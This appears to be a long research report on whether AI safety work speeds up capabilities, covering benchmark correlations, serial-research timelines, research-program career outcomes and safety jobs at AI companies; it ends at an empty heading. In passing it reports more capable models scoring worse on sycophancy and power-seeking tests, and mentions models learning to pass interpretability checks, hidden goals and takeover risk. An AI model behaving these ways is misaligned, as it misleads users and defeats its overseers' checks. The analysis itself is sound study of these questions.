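If better models automatically score higher on safety tests, a company can call any improvement safety progress. The 2024 paper *Safetywashing* tested how often that might happen. It took 26 chatbots' results on a dozen capability tests, covering areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination that best separated the models. This combination gave each model a capabilities score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chatbots' test results.

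Spearman's correlation was then used to measure how closely the models' ranking by capabilities score matched their ranking on each safety test. It is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capabilities and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety, the correlation is 80%. The capability tests themselves had an average correlation of 67.5% with the capabilities score, so a safety test that reaches that level measures much the same thing as they do.

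| Safety test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
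| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful or power-seeking choices in games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

Higher scores mean greater safety on every test, so the last two rows mean that more capable models behaved worse. More capable models were better at knowing what is right, but not at doing it. *Safetywashing* warns against treating this as a rule, because small changes in a test can reverse the result. In one test of bias, scores on the ambiguous questions had a correlation of −37.3% with capability, but scores on the unambiguous ones had a correlation of 76.8%. With only 26 models, a correlation between about −39% and 39% could be due to chance.

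Chatbots' calibration error was also 11.5% higher on average than that of raw models, meaning that their stated confidence was a poorer guide to how often they were right. Calibration was only weakly related to capability, so turning a model into a chatbot seems to worsen its calibration.

A high correlation does not show that safety research improves capabilities, because it compares different models, and large models may do better on a safety test simply because they know more. In the alignment dial experiment, which changed one model at a time, TruthfulQA scores rose as mathematics scores fell, although the two usually rise together across models. The correlations show which tests a company could pass by building a bigger model, but they cannot be used to measure *k*.

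The models in the 2024 comparison, such as Llama 3 70B, are now old, and newer studies of reasoning models disagree about whether safety improves with capability. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared how well 32 models resist attack. The three safest all reason before they answer, and the paper attributes their safety to their ability to reflect on a request. It also found that further training, and training a small model to copy a large one, may weaken safety. By contrast, *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) made the same models reason at greater length. Their accuracy on ordinary questions rose, but their safety fell under every kind of attack tested.

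The two results are compatible. Companies that build reasoning models may also train them more heavily to refuse harmful requests, which would make those models safer than others even if longer reasoning makes each of them easier to mislead. Testing one model under different conditions better measures the effect of reasoning, and safety and capability conflicted in that test.

### Which kinds of safety work spill over?

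*Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an undated guide to projects that serve both capabilities and alignment, lists training on feedback, interpretability, evaluations and help for people who supervise AI systems. It does not estimate how much each adds to capabilities. That probably depends on how directly a company can use the results to train its next model.

Preference training, which includes RLHF and its successors, ranks highest on that measure. A company that learns to make a model follow people's wishes more closely can sell the improvement immediately. The methods also move easily between safety and capability research. Feedback on each step of a model's reasoning began partly as a way to supervise systems too capable for people to check. That safety problem is called scalable oversight, and *Safetywashing* observed in 2024 that researchers increasingly used the term for work on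 improving mathematics scores. *SAVeR²* takes a method from capability research, rewards that a program can check, and applies it to safety. The spillover is not always positive even for preference training, as the losses in the 2025 experiment with the alignment dial show.

Evaluations built for safety research can also help capability researchers by giving them a target. GPQA's science questions were intended for experiments in supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, but a developer can also use them to check whether a new model is better at science. Tests of whether a model resists attack help capability research much less. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* found that commercial models are vulnerable when users can write the opening words of the model's reply. A company can fix that by restricting the feature, which makes the model safer but no more capable. The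 scaling laws helped capability research far more, because companies used their reliable forecasts of capability to decide where to spend money.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, contributes less directly to better products. A researcher who finds the cause of an error may be able to correct it, and knowing which parts of a model do the reasoning can help developers avoid damaging them during safety training. But safety researchers have a reason not to use their findings in training. Amodei has argued that a model trained against an interpretability tool may learn to pass the tool's checks, which would make the tool unreliable. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, researchers have traced some refusals to particular components, but only in certain models and types of attack. This helps explain how a model refuses, and perhaps how an attacker could prevent refusals, but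 it does not make the model better at mathematics.

The case that theoretical safety research has little spillover into capabilities rests mainly on argument. A proof about which goals a future system would keep has no obvious use in this year's product. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses a more practical theory, that some safety training changes a model's refusals more readily than its underlying knowledge and reasoning. Evidence from selected models is consistent with this theory but doesn't establish it in general. If the theory is right, developers would learn that their safety training may be superficial, but not how to make a model more capable. Theories about capabilities themselves can help developers do that, as the scaling laws did.

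These differences matter when a capability researcher moves to safety research. Her move slows capability progress only if *k* is smaller than 1 − *r*, the part of her old work that nobody replaces. If her employer and the rest of the field replace 80% of her old work, *k* has to be below 0.2. It could easily be higher if she joins a preference-training team at an AI company, where the work resembles her old job and goes straight into products. It is much less likely to be higher if she works on alignment theory or tests whether models resist attack.

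## When work advances both, does safety gain?

Safety research can add to capabilities through spillovers, not only subtract from them. But for someone who wants capabilities slowed, *k*, the capability progress that safety work produces as a by-product, is a drawback. Safety research can also speed up capabilities by removing an obstacle. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, points out that companies can't make good use of uncontrollable systems, either in products or to automate research. Unsolved alignment problems may therefore hold capabilities back.

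Researchers sometimes defend work of this kind by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for alignment theory, rejected that defense in *A note about differential technological development*. He thought most such work does more harm than good because it saves researchers hours of work but leaves less calendar time for alignment research.

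### Twenty-five years that nobody can shorten

Soares illustrated this with a toy model. In it, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four serial pieces of 25 years each. Four people could work on these at the same time, but adding more people would not finish any of them in less than 25 years.

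If advanced AI is 26 years away, the field has one year to spare. Research that brings AI forward by two years leaves only 24, too few to finish the long pieces, even if the same research completed all 900 of the other person-years.

In this model, 36 researchers could do the 900 person-years of safety work in 25 years, so 40 competent ones would be enough. Once there are that many, a capability researcher who moves to safety helps only by delaying AI. Under logarithmic returns, by contrast, the average mover's safety work helps more than the delay does.

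Soares expects some alignment work to require long sequences of steps that must be done in order, because he thinks the field still lacks the right concepts. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity without years of concentrated thought. He also believes that technical fields often build on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation replaces them. By contrast, many people can study the behavior of today's models in parallel. He therefore looks more favorably on some theoretical work that might advance capabilities, provided the researchers don't publish results that would bring advanced AI closer.

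His conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 25 years. The table varies that figure while keeping the total at 1,000 person-years, and assumes people can divide the parallel work as they like. The two-year speed-up comes with 300 person-years of finished safety work.

| Longest serial piece | 40 researchers, AI in 26 years | 40 researchers, AI in 24 years | 30 researchers, AI in 26 years | 30 researchers, AI in 24 years |
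|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Solved | Solved | Too few people | Solved |
| 25 years | Solved | Too little time | Too few people | Too little time |
| 30 years | Too little time | Too little time | Too little time | Too little time |

The speed-up causes the larger field to fail only if the longest piece of work takes more than 24 years and no more than 26. If that piece takes ten years, the speed-up does the larger field no harm and lets the smaller field finish, when it would otherwise have run out of working time. If the piece takes 30 years, the larger field fails even without the speed-up.

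The trade is a gamble because nobody knows how long the longest piece will take. If every length up to 50 years is equally likely, the chance of having enough serial time is 52% with 26 years left and 48% with 24. The trade is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing the parallel work by more than a twelfth, for example from 60% to above 65%. If AI arrives in 2033, about seven years from now, losing two years cuts the chance of having enough serial time from 14% to 10%, so the trade would have to raise the chance of finishing the parallel work by more than two-fifths. Soares's warning is therefore stronger when time is short, as long as a quick solution remains possible.

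Most safety projects speed AI up by far less than two years. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. If powerful AI is seven years away, losing four weeks causes a relative drop of about 1% in the chance of having enough time for research that must be done in sequence. A good piece of alignment research could plausibly make up for that.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that even small speed-ups matter because progress compounds. A reader replied that compounding doesn't lengthen the head start. If capabilities double every year, a discovery that raises them by 6% puts them about a month ahead. Ten years later the absolute gap in capabilities is a thousand times larger, but AI still reaches each level only one month early. This holds whenever the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. An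 early discovery does more damage only if it changes something else, such as how much investors are willing to spend.

Readers of Soares's post also questioned whether alignment research has parts that must be done serially. One thought that engineering is much easier than mathematics to divide among many people, as the speed of wartime technology suggests. The reply was that large numbers of engineers can help only after somebody has worked out what to build, and that alignment has not reached that stage. Another reader suggested that rough methods might be enough if they worked on today's systems, which could then help develop methods for the next ones, and so on. That could avoid the need for 25 years of serial work, but only if the methods stayed ahead of capabilities, which would probably require an agreement not to build systems that nobody knows how to align.

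### Does safety research need more capable systems?

The main reason to accept some speed-up in AI capabilities is that safety researchers need capable systems to study. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* calls this the capability-enabled safety hypothesis. Anthropic gave it as a major reason the company exists in *Core Views on AI Safety*, its 2023 statement of strategy. *The Checklist*, a plan for safety work at Anthropic, adds that the company could lose access to frontier technology if a training run failed or it missed a breakthrough.

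Some research depends on capable systems. RLHF, for instance, needs a language model that already partly understands what people ask. One of Soares's readers gave an example from interpretability. Shallow networks trained to recognize handwritten digits learn filters that people can't interpret, whereas the filters of deeper networks trained on photographs mostly make sense.

Soares answers the hypothesis with an imaginary conversation in which a capability researcher tells him that once a dangerous system is close, the best minds and a lot of money will turn to alignment, so a few calendar years will contain many researcher-years. Soares doubts there will be even a few years. He expects several groups to make the same discoveries, security to be poor, and some people to continue anyway. Even if the researchers did arrive, he argues, they couldn't do 25 years of work in five if each step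 depends on the one before.

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika argue instead in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that safety researchers can let others build AI systems and study them afterwards, because many neglected safety problems don't require better systems and capability research has no shortage of people. This is a good argument against joining capability research to help safety. It is weaker for research that requires a company's unreleased models, because the company decides who can use them.

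A third answer is that safety research does need capable systems, but that this is not a reason to hurry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster development leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability. Suppose AI passes through four levels before it becomes dangerous, and a year of safety research is worth one unit at the first level, two at the second, three at the third and four at the fourth.

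| Schedule | Years at each level | Total years | Safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Race | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Hurry, then wait | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 8 | 26 |

The third schedule is the best, so the hypothesis can justify moving quickly through the early levels only if developers then wait at the last one. If they don't, they end up with the second schedule, which is the worst. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that tests for dangerous capabilities and hidden goals are much less useful if nobody can hold back when a test finds one.

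Some safety researchers also see a benefit in advancing capabilities early because it reduces overhang, the abilities that existing technology could support but nobody has yet brought out. Christiano argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer and then faced a more abrupt change. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that bringing out hidden abilities is itself capability progress. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in steps. Only a small circle of users knew about the technique for a few years, and once it became public, companies trained their models to reason this way.

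One reader described a hypothetical case in which closing an overhang would clearly be good. In it, pressing a button completes half of the remaining capability research at once, and then capability research stops for as long as that half would have taken. Safety researchers get better systems to study and lose no time. In practice there is no pause, because other researchers immediately continue from the new level.

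### Can anyone measure the balance?

Hendrycks and Mazeika say safety research should improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. They want researchers to check this for their own projects by measuring how much a method advances the safety goal and how much it raises general capabilities. They call the second effect a capabilities externality, and advise more cautious researchers to aim for almost none.

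They applied this to anomaly detection, in which a model detects that an input is unlike anything it was trained on and can, for instance, call for a human. In their data on image classifiers, more accurate models were usually better at detecting anomalies too. In the invented numbers below, each extra point of accuracy brings half a point of anomaly detection.

| Model | Accuracy | Anomaly detection | Detection expected at that accuracy | Gain beyond expectation |
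|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| More capable model | 80 | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| Original with a special detection method | 76 | 78 | 70 | 8 |

Under the rule, the third model counts as safety progress, but the second doesn't, because ordinary capability research would have produced its gain in detection.

This comparison works because accuracy and anomaly detection are both easy to score. Even then, the choice of scale can reverse the result. Suppose a method raises the share of attacks a model resists from 90% to 99%, and its mathematics score from 50% to 60%. Dividing the first score by the second gives 1.8 before and 1.65 after, so safety has fallen relative to capability. But Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend counting reliability in nines, where 90% is one nine and 99% is two. The number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. On that scale,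 the mathematics score rises only from 0.30 to 0.40, and the ratio improves from 3.3 to 5.0.

Resistance to attacks is better measured in nines (99%, 99.9% and so on), because that scale reflects the removal of nine-tenths of the failures, but there is no established way to decide how many nines of safety are worth one point on a mathematics benchmark. The stricter version of the rule avoids this problem, because a safety method that leaves capabilities unchanged improves the balance on any scale.

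Capability and safety scores also differ as evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) observes that capability research has to show what a system can do, while safety research has to show what nobody can make it do, even in conditions no test covered. If a model passes 99.9% of a safety test, the 0.1% it fails is more informative than the rest.

Choosing a safety score is hard because some scores also track capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika advised people working on truthfulness to concentrate on honesty and calibration, because raising accuracy is capability research. Both later worked on *Safetywashing*, which found that the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with chatbots' accuracy. Another measure, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

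The difference arises because the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Lower scores are better. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. But in the yes-or-no version of the score, the first gets 0.09 and the second gets 0.24, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated when it isn't.

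Tests of resistance to deliberate attack differ just as much in how their scores relate to capabilities. Scores on one older test, built from sentences chosen to fool earlier models, had an 81.5% correlation with capabilities. For three tests of jailbreaks and similar attacks, the correlation was between −28% and −43%. *Safetywashing* found that around half of the safety tests closely followed capabilities, and that arguments about what a test ought to measure were poor predictors of which ones did.

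*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that pays only for projects whose measured correlation with capabilities stays below a threshold. This would exclude projects that merely make models better at everything. But *Safetywashing* calculated its correlations for tests across many models, not for projects, and much theoretical work has no test scores to correlate with capabilities. A low correlation also doesn't mean that a test measures anything important. The fund would need to test each method on an otherwise unchanged model, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended, and still judge whether the safety goal was worth pursuing.

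### One project, several risks

Even a perfect measurement of the balance between safety and capabilities would treat safety as a single quantity. Some critics think these categories are too coarse for deciding what research to support, because the same project can lower one risk and raise another. Scalable oversight, for example, gives AI systems more accurate feedback, which makes them less likely to learn the wrong goals. But it also makes them easier to sell, which could intensify competition and bring other dangers sooner.

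*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) examines one such conflict. Techniques that give people fine control over an AI's behavior reduce the chance that it takes over against everyone's wishes, but they may also help a malicious person who controls it. Whether a particular technique does so is an empirical question, and the paper recommends that alignment papers briefly assess this. It also suggests seeking methods that prevent a takeover without giving anyone that much control.

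Suppose a technique cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 5% to 4% but raises the risk of catastrophic misuse by a quarter. If the misuse risk started at 2%, it rises to 2.5%, and the two risks together fall from 7% to 6.5%. If it started at 6%, it rises to 7.5%, and the total rises from 11% to 11.5%. (These totals ignore the small chance that both happen.) Two people could agree about what the technique does and still disagree about whether to call it safety research, because one of them is more worried about misuse.

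Making a system safer can raise the overall risk if it persuades a developer to deploy a system they would otherwise have held back. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that selfish developers who value their own survival should still accept larger risks than would be rational for humanity. For example, a company might release a system only if the risk of catastrophe is below 5%. If safety research lowers the risk from 8% to 4%, the company releases the system, and the public faces a 4% risk instead of none. But if a less careful rival would have released the same system at 8%, the research has halved the risk.

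The two labels still have some use despite this objection, because tests of whether a model resists attack are easy to tell apart from methods for training it more cheaply. But a researcher who moves from a capability team to scalable oversight may have changed which risks she adds to without clearly reducing the total, and her move would count as a gain for safety in a headcount.

### Would slower progress lower the risk?

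So far this report has treated faster capability progress as harmful, which assumes the talent argument's fourth premise, that slower capability progress lowers risk. Beckstead (2015) tested that premise in *Differential Technological Development*, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. He compared two effects of getting advanced AI sooner. People have less time to prepare for it, but if it turns out to be safe, they spend fewer years exposed to other dangers it could help remove.

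Beckstead's figures came from a survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, of which 5 percentage points came from AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, which gives about 0.165 points a year. He also assumed that safe advanced AI would make those other risks negligible, so getting it one year earlier would remove 0.165 points of risk. The speed-up does harm overall only if it raises the risk from AI by more than that, from 5% to above 5.165%, which is a relative increase of more than 3.3%.

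Beckstead's model doesn't determine how much the risk from AI would rise, but he gave an example. If 20 more years of safety research would cut that risk from 5% to 2.5%, each lost year would add an average of 0.125 percentage points. That is less than 0.165, so speeding AI up would lower the total risk. If ten years of research were enough to halve the risk, each lost year would add 0.25 points, and speeding AI up would raise the total risk. The two effects balance if halving the risk takes about 15 years.

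The relative size of the two risks matters even more. Beckstead calculated how much the risk from AI would have to rise to cancel the benefit of getting AI one year earlier.

| Risk from AI compared with all other risks | Rise in AI risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| One-tenth as large | 11.76% |
| Three-tenths as large | 3.92% |
| Equal | 1.18% |
| Three times as large | 0.39% |
| Ten times as large | 0.12% |

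In Beckstead's example, each lost year of preparation raises the risk from AI by 2.5% of its value. Anyone who thinks that risk is more than about 0.47 times as large as all other risks combined should then consider speeding up harmful. The conference's median figures give a ratio of 0.36, slightly below that threshold, so by those estimates speeding up is not harmful. People who believe AI is more dangerous than everything else combined can therefore accept the fourth premise on his assumptions, unless they think preparation achieves much less than in his example.

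Beckstead thought it unclear whether the effect is positive or negative, and several of his reasons concern timing. Other risks won't be spread evenly over the century. If AI arrives in 2050 and a dangerous form of nanotechnology in 2060, getting AI a few years earlier doesn't change the risk from nanotechnology. Preparation might work better when AI is further along, or might soon run into diminishing returns. Safe AI might also leave some dangers in place, such as nuclear weapons.

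Other reasons concern the world in which AI arrives. An earlier date could change which country gets it first, and whether that happens during peace or tension. A later date could mean more powerful chips and robots are already available, making the first advanced systems more dangerous from the start. Beckstead also had little confidence in the survey, whose participants were probably unusually worried about catastrophes.

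In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead asks what would be best for people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many of the parameter values he tried, the best plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

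In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. But the paper doesn't test the fourth premise, because a risk can be worth taking for the patients and still be larger than it would have been with more preparation. In a note on the paper, Bostrom says he had planned to analyze which timing minimizes existential risk but left that out because of length.

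Safety research may also reduce risk a good deal without any slowdown in capability research. In one scenario in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an AI company spends 18 months developing systems that surpass top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, with a larger share early on, cuts that chance to 51% while capability research continues at full speed. The best rule tested that also slows capability research lowers it by less than one more percentage point. These figures depend on assumed risks and on the assumption that safety work doesn't itself advance capabilities. Slowing down becomes more useful when customers have already given up a lot of computing power.

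## Where do people recruited for AI safety end up working?

Recruitment into AI safety can draw researchers away from capability teams, as the talent argument assumes. It can also add researchers to those teams, if people train for safety and then take jobs building more powerful models. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) listed this among the criticisms of programs like his own, and called those criticisms real and important. The best way to check whether it happens is to look at what alumni of such programs went on to do.

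### What MATS fellows do next

People who discuss safety training often repeat that 80% of MATS alumni work on safety and 10% on capabilities. The first number comes from MATS, which said in its call for summer 2026 applications that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security.

The second number is harder to trace. The same invitation gives 10% as the share of alumni who have co-founded AI safety startups, among which MATS counts Apollo Research and Timaeus. Separately, a member of MATS's staff has said that alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capability jobs by eight to one. If 80% are in safety, that would put about 10% in capabilities. Both 10% figures may be right, since they measure different things.

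In an earlier and much more detailed survey from early to mid-2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programs (winter 2021–22 to summer 2023) about their careers. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control (the study of how to keep a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned). Another 29% did alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) worked on capabilities.

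Of the 72 alumni who answered the MATS survey, 56 (78%) worked on alignment. These 72 were 46% of all alumni, which implies a total of about 157, so about 85 didn't answer. People who have left the field seem less likely to fill in a survey from a safety fellowship, so the true share was probably below 78%. If half of the 85 worked on alignment, it was about 63%.

MATS first put the share of its alumni working on capabilities at 7%. It then found that two of the five people counted had not finished the program by the cutoff date, and that two of the other three had answered too late for the statistics. Including those two late responses would give three out of 74, or 4.1%, according to *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, but Kidd thought this figure would be misleading because several other alumni had also answered late. MATS said one of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining,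 the long first stage of training in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Another combined pretraining with alignment there. The third selected capabilities even though they worked at a startup incubator on companies meant to improve AI safety.

The survey's categories can also overstate how many alumni work on safety, because alumni chose them based on what they think their work is for. Kidd explained that alumni on the safety teams of AI companies generally chose alignment, although some chose capabilities as well. Someone who trains chatbots on human preferences in such a team therefore counts as a safety researcher, even though preference training probably contributes more to capabilities than any other kind of safety work.

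A wider count covers 647 current fellows and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS. Its compiler estimated that about 30 of them, or 4.5%, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. The compiler used AI tools to extract the data, judged each case by eye, and warned that the results were only a rough guide. Some of the 30 may work in policy or security. But several of the nine fellowships train people for government or journalism, so the share among technical researchers could be higher.

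| Estimate | People covered | Share in capability work |
|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, as published | 72 | 1.4% |
| MATS survey, with late replies | 74 | 4.1% |
| Nine fellowships, staff of frontier companies outside safety teams | 647 | 4.5% |
| Eight-to-one ratio, if 80% work in safety | MATS alumni | 10% |

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. It cautions that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound on how well the program works.

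None of these figures gives the share of alumni who work at AI companies across all roles. One reader of MATS's career data put that share at 27%, and was nervous even about the alumni who do safety work at those companies. It is unclear how many of the companies build frontier models.

The surveys provide little evidence that MATS takes many people from capability teams. Almost half of the 63 fellows in the winter of 2023–24 were still studying for a degree. MATS asked what they would have done that winter without the program, and allowed more than one answer. 24% mentioned alignment research without a mentor, and 21% mentioned a job at a technology company that does not work on alignment. Such a company might train large models, or it might make unrelated software.

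### How much leakage would cancel the benefit?

A program that sends some of its graduates to capability teams can still help safety, because safety is the smaller field. A reader of Kidd's post illustrated this with invented numbers. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a program trains 1,000 more who split evenly between the two, the ratio of capability to safety workers falls from 10:1 to 7:1.

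The ratio slightly overstates the program's benefit, because capability research has also grown by 5%. If that growth brings advanced AI 5% closer, a ten-year timeline shrinks to about nine and a half years. Total safety work done in that time still rises by 43%, because 50% more people are doing it. But research whose steps must be done one after another loses nearly six months.

The MATS staff member who gave the eight-to-one ratio also guessed that a program would break even if it produced one median safety researcher for every 100 capability researchers, but said one for every ten was also "not crazy". If returns are logarithmic, the break-even point is the ratio between the sizes of the two fields. With 600 people in safety, that is 17 capability recruits per safety recruit if 10,000 people work on capabilities, and 1.7 if 1,000 do. A ratio of 100 to one would require 60,000 capability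 researchers.

A ratio of eight safety recruits to each capability recruit comfortably meets all of these thresholds. Even with only 1,000 capability researchers, the eight add 1.3% to safety while the one adds 0.1% to capabilities. But if that one recruit were 20 times as productive as the average capability researcher, they would add 2% to capabilities, which outweighs what the other eight add to safety. Alumni surveys would miss this kind of leakage, which could do the most damage, because they count recruits without measuring their productivity.

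### Founders and leavers

The people who have moved the most talent between safety and capabilities probably did it by founding companies. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they feared one careless or self-interested company controlling advanced AI. Several of its senior researchers left to found Anthropic in 2021, largely out of concern about safety. Both companies then hired many people to make models more capable.

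People in the safety movement disagree about whether it is to blame for this. One participant in a discussion about training programs argued that if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as a result of recruiting people to worry about AI, that recruiting has probably done much more harm than good. Others answered that anyone who counts the companies as a harm must also count the rest of the movement as a benefit, including the many people who were studying the danger before governments took an interest. One of them thought that without the movement, the world would have faced the same risks with less understanding and less time to prepare.

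That reply is right about how to count, but it holds only if the acceleration was modest, and guesses range from weeks to years. It is more convincing about future recruits. Investors who have never thought about extinction now put so much money into AI that one more worried recruit can hardly speed it up the way the early founders may have.

Mechanize is a smaller and more recent case. Three researchers from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures trends in AI, founded the company in 2025 to automate all work in the economy. It builds simulated workplaces in which AI companies can train their models. Many people who worried about AI risk had regarded Epoch as part of their own effort, and some felt betrayed. But Epoch's staff were more forecasters than safety researchers, so a headcount of technical safety researchers would not have included the loss. Forecasting skills are also directly useful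 to capability research, as OpenAI's work on scaling laws had already shown.

Few of the best-known safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 went into ordinary capability work. Jan Leike co-led a team that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power. He resigned in May, complaining that products had taken priority over safety, and joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research. His co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, founded Safe Superintelligence, whose goal of building safe superintelligence makes it hard to classify as either a safety or a capability company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance, left to do independent forecasting and issue public warnings. Each departure was a much smaller loss to the safety field as a whole than to OpenAI's safety effort.

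Some researchers also move from capabilities to safety, though not always permanently. Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of modern deep learning, turned to safety research in 2023 and later founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build AI systems that don't pursue goals of their own. John Schulman, whose team developed ChatGPT, left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment. About six months later he left Anthropic to become chief scientist at Thinking Machines Lab, a new AI company.

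These people are famous partly because their moves made the news. Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of researchers moving in both directions between safety and capability work. The alumni surveys come closest, but they begin with people who had already chosen safety, so they cannot show how many capability researchers ever switch. A study based on published papers would miss much of the staff of AI companies.

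### Safety jobs at AI companies

Many safety researchers work for companies that also do capability research. Remmelt Ellen thinks this makes their work harmful. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (Ellen, 2024) gives four reasons to avoid DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ellen calls them AGI labs because they aim to build artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human-level general abilities.

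He doubts, to begin with, that safety researchers can catch up while other engineers at the same company keep making the models larger and connecting them to more of the outside world. He also thinks that their results help the company sell more capable products, and that what they learn about dangerous abilities can inspire colleagues to build them. Under pressure from competitors, managers can reassign a safety researcher to work she never signed up for. (He had heard at third hand that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend hours on its Gemini models, but said that he could not confirm it.)

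His last reason, the most relevant to competition for talent, is that a company that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit idealistic capability researchers and win over politicians and customers. If he is right, hiring safety researchers also helps a company hire capability researchers.

The size of this effect depends on who would have taken the jobs otherwise. Suppose a safety team of 50 makes a company respectable enough for five good capability researchers to accept offers they would have refused. If the company could have filled those posts with people 80% as good, it gains the equivalent of one researcher, or 0.02 for each member of the safety team. If the five would have gone to a rival, capability research as a whole gains almost nothing. Ellen's objection is strongest for a company that needs particular people who would not work for anyone they thought reckless. Anthropic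 may have been such a company in its early years.

A commenter on Ellen's post disagreed with nearly all of it. The commenter argued that if a worried researcher turns the job down, someone less able and less worried will take it, and the company will advertise its concern for safety anyway. The commenter also argued that beliefs within an organization tend to converge, so a company with no worried staff will end up less careful. The commenter even favored capability jobs for worried researchers, because people in those jobs see more of what the company is building and because colleagues can easily dismiss a warning from someone whose job is to give warnings.

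Somebody asked Ellen whether he would prefer that nobody at these companies worked on safety. He said he would welcome staff who narrowed what the systems are for and who may use them, as engineers do in other industries, but he didn't expect the companies' leaders to allow it. He opposed safety roles that were nearly ceremonial. Someone replied that even a ceremonial role is useful because the person in it learns what the company is doing, eats lunch with capability researchers who might otherwise talk only to each other, and is already in place if the company's internal politics change.

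Ellen wanted to see whistleblowing as evidence for this, but he knew of no researcher at these companies who had done it. A few months later, in June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees publicly asked AI companies to let staff warn about risks without retaliation. That weakens his argument somewhat, but most of those who gave their names had already left, which suggests that staying inside a company had not made it easy to speak out.

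### What 80,000 Hours advertises

Ellen's complaint was also about 80,000 Hours, whose job board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic under a heading that called them "handpicked". Some, such as IT support and prompt engineering, had little to do with safety. He objected that readers could click straight through to an application without seeing the charity's article on the dangers of such work, and suggested linking to that article's advice on reducing the harm beside each listing. After he first wrote to the charity in 2023, it removed one post, a software engineering job on a team that handled human data, because the job looked more focused on capabilities than it had at first.

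Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied to Ellen's post that a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, could be the best next step for some readers, and that this was the main reason for listing such jobs. Ellen thought this ignored the downside that people in those jobs help the companies grow.

Over the following months, the charity moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. In July 2024, *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* accused OpenAI of manipulation, recklessness and neglect of existential safety. It allowed that some people might still have good reason to work there, but argued that charities should not send the company free recruits. The manager of the job board answered that he, too, had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety. He said that a listing was not an endorsement, and that the only OpenAI jobs the board now listed were in information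 security and direct safety work. The charity has since told another critic that it does not post capability roles at companies like OpenAI.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* still advises that, in general, the decision is complicated. It says that such a job could be the best option for some readers but that some of these jobs might be extremely harmful, and it tells readers to be willing to leave. Koehler (2024), introducing the latest version, said the charity had revised the 2023 original because events had made it more concerned about the companies.

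The narrower list addresses part of Ellen's case because it no longer groups security engineers who protect models from theft with people who build products. It does not address his claim that a good safety team makes a company more attractive to everyone else.

### Should a worried person take a capability job?

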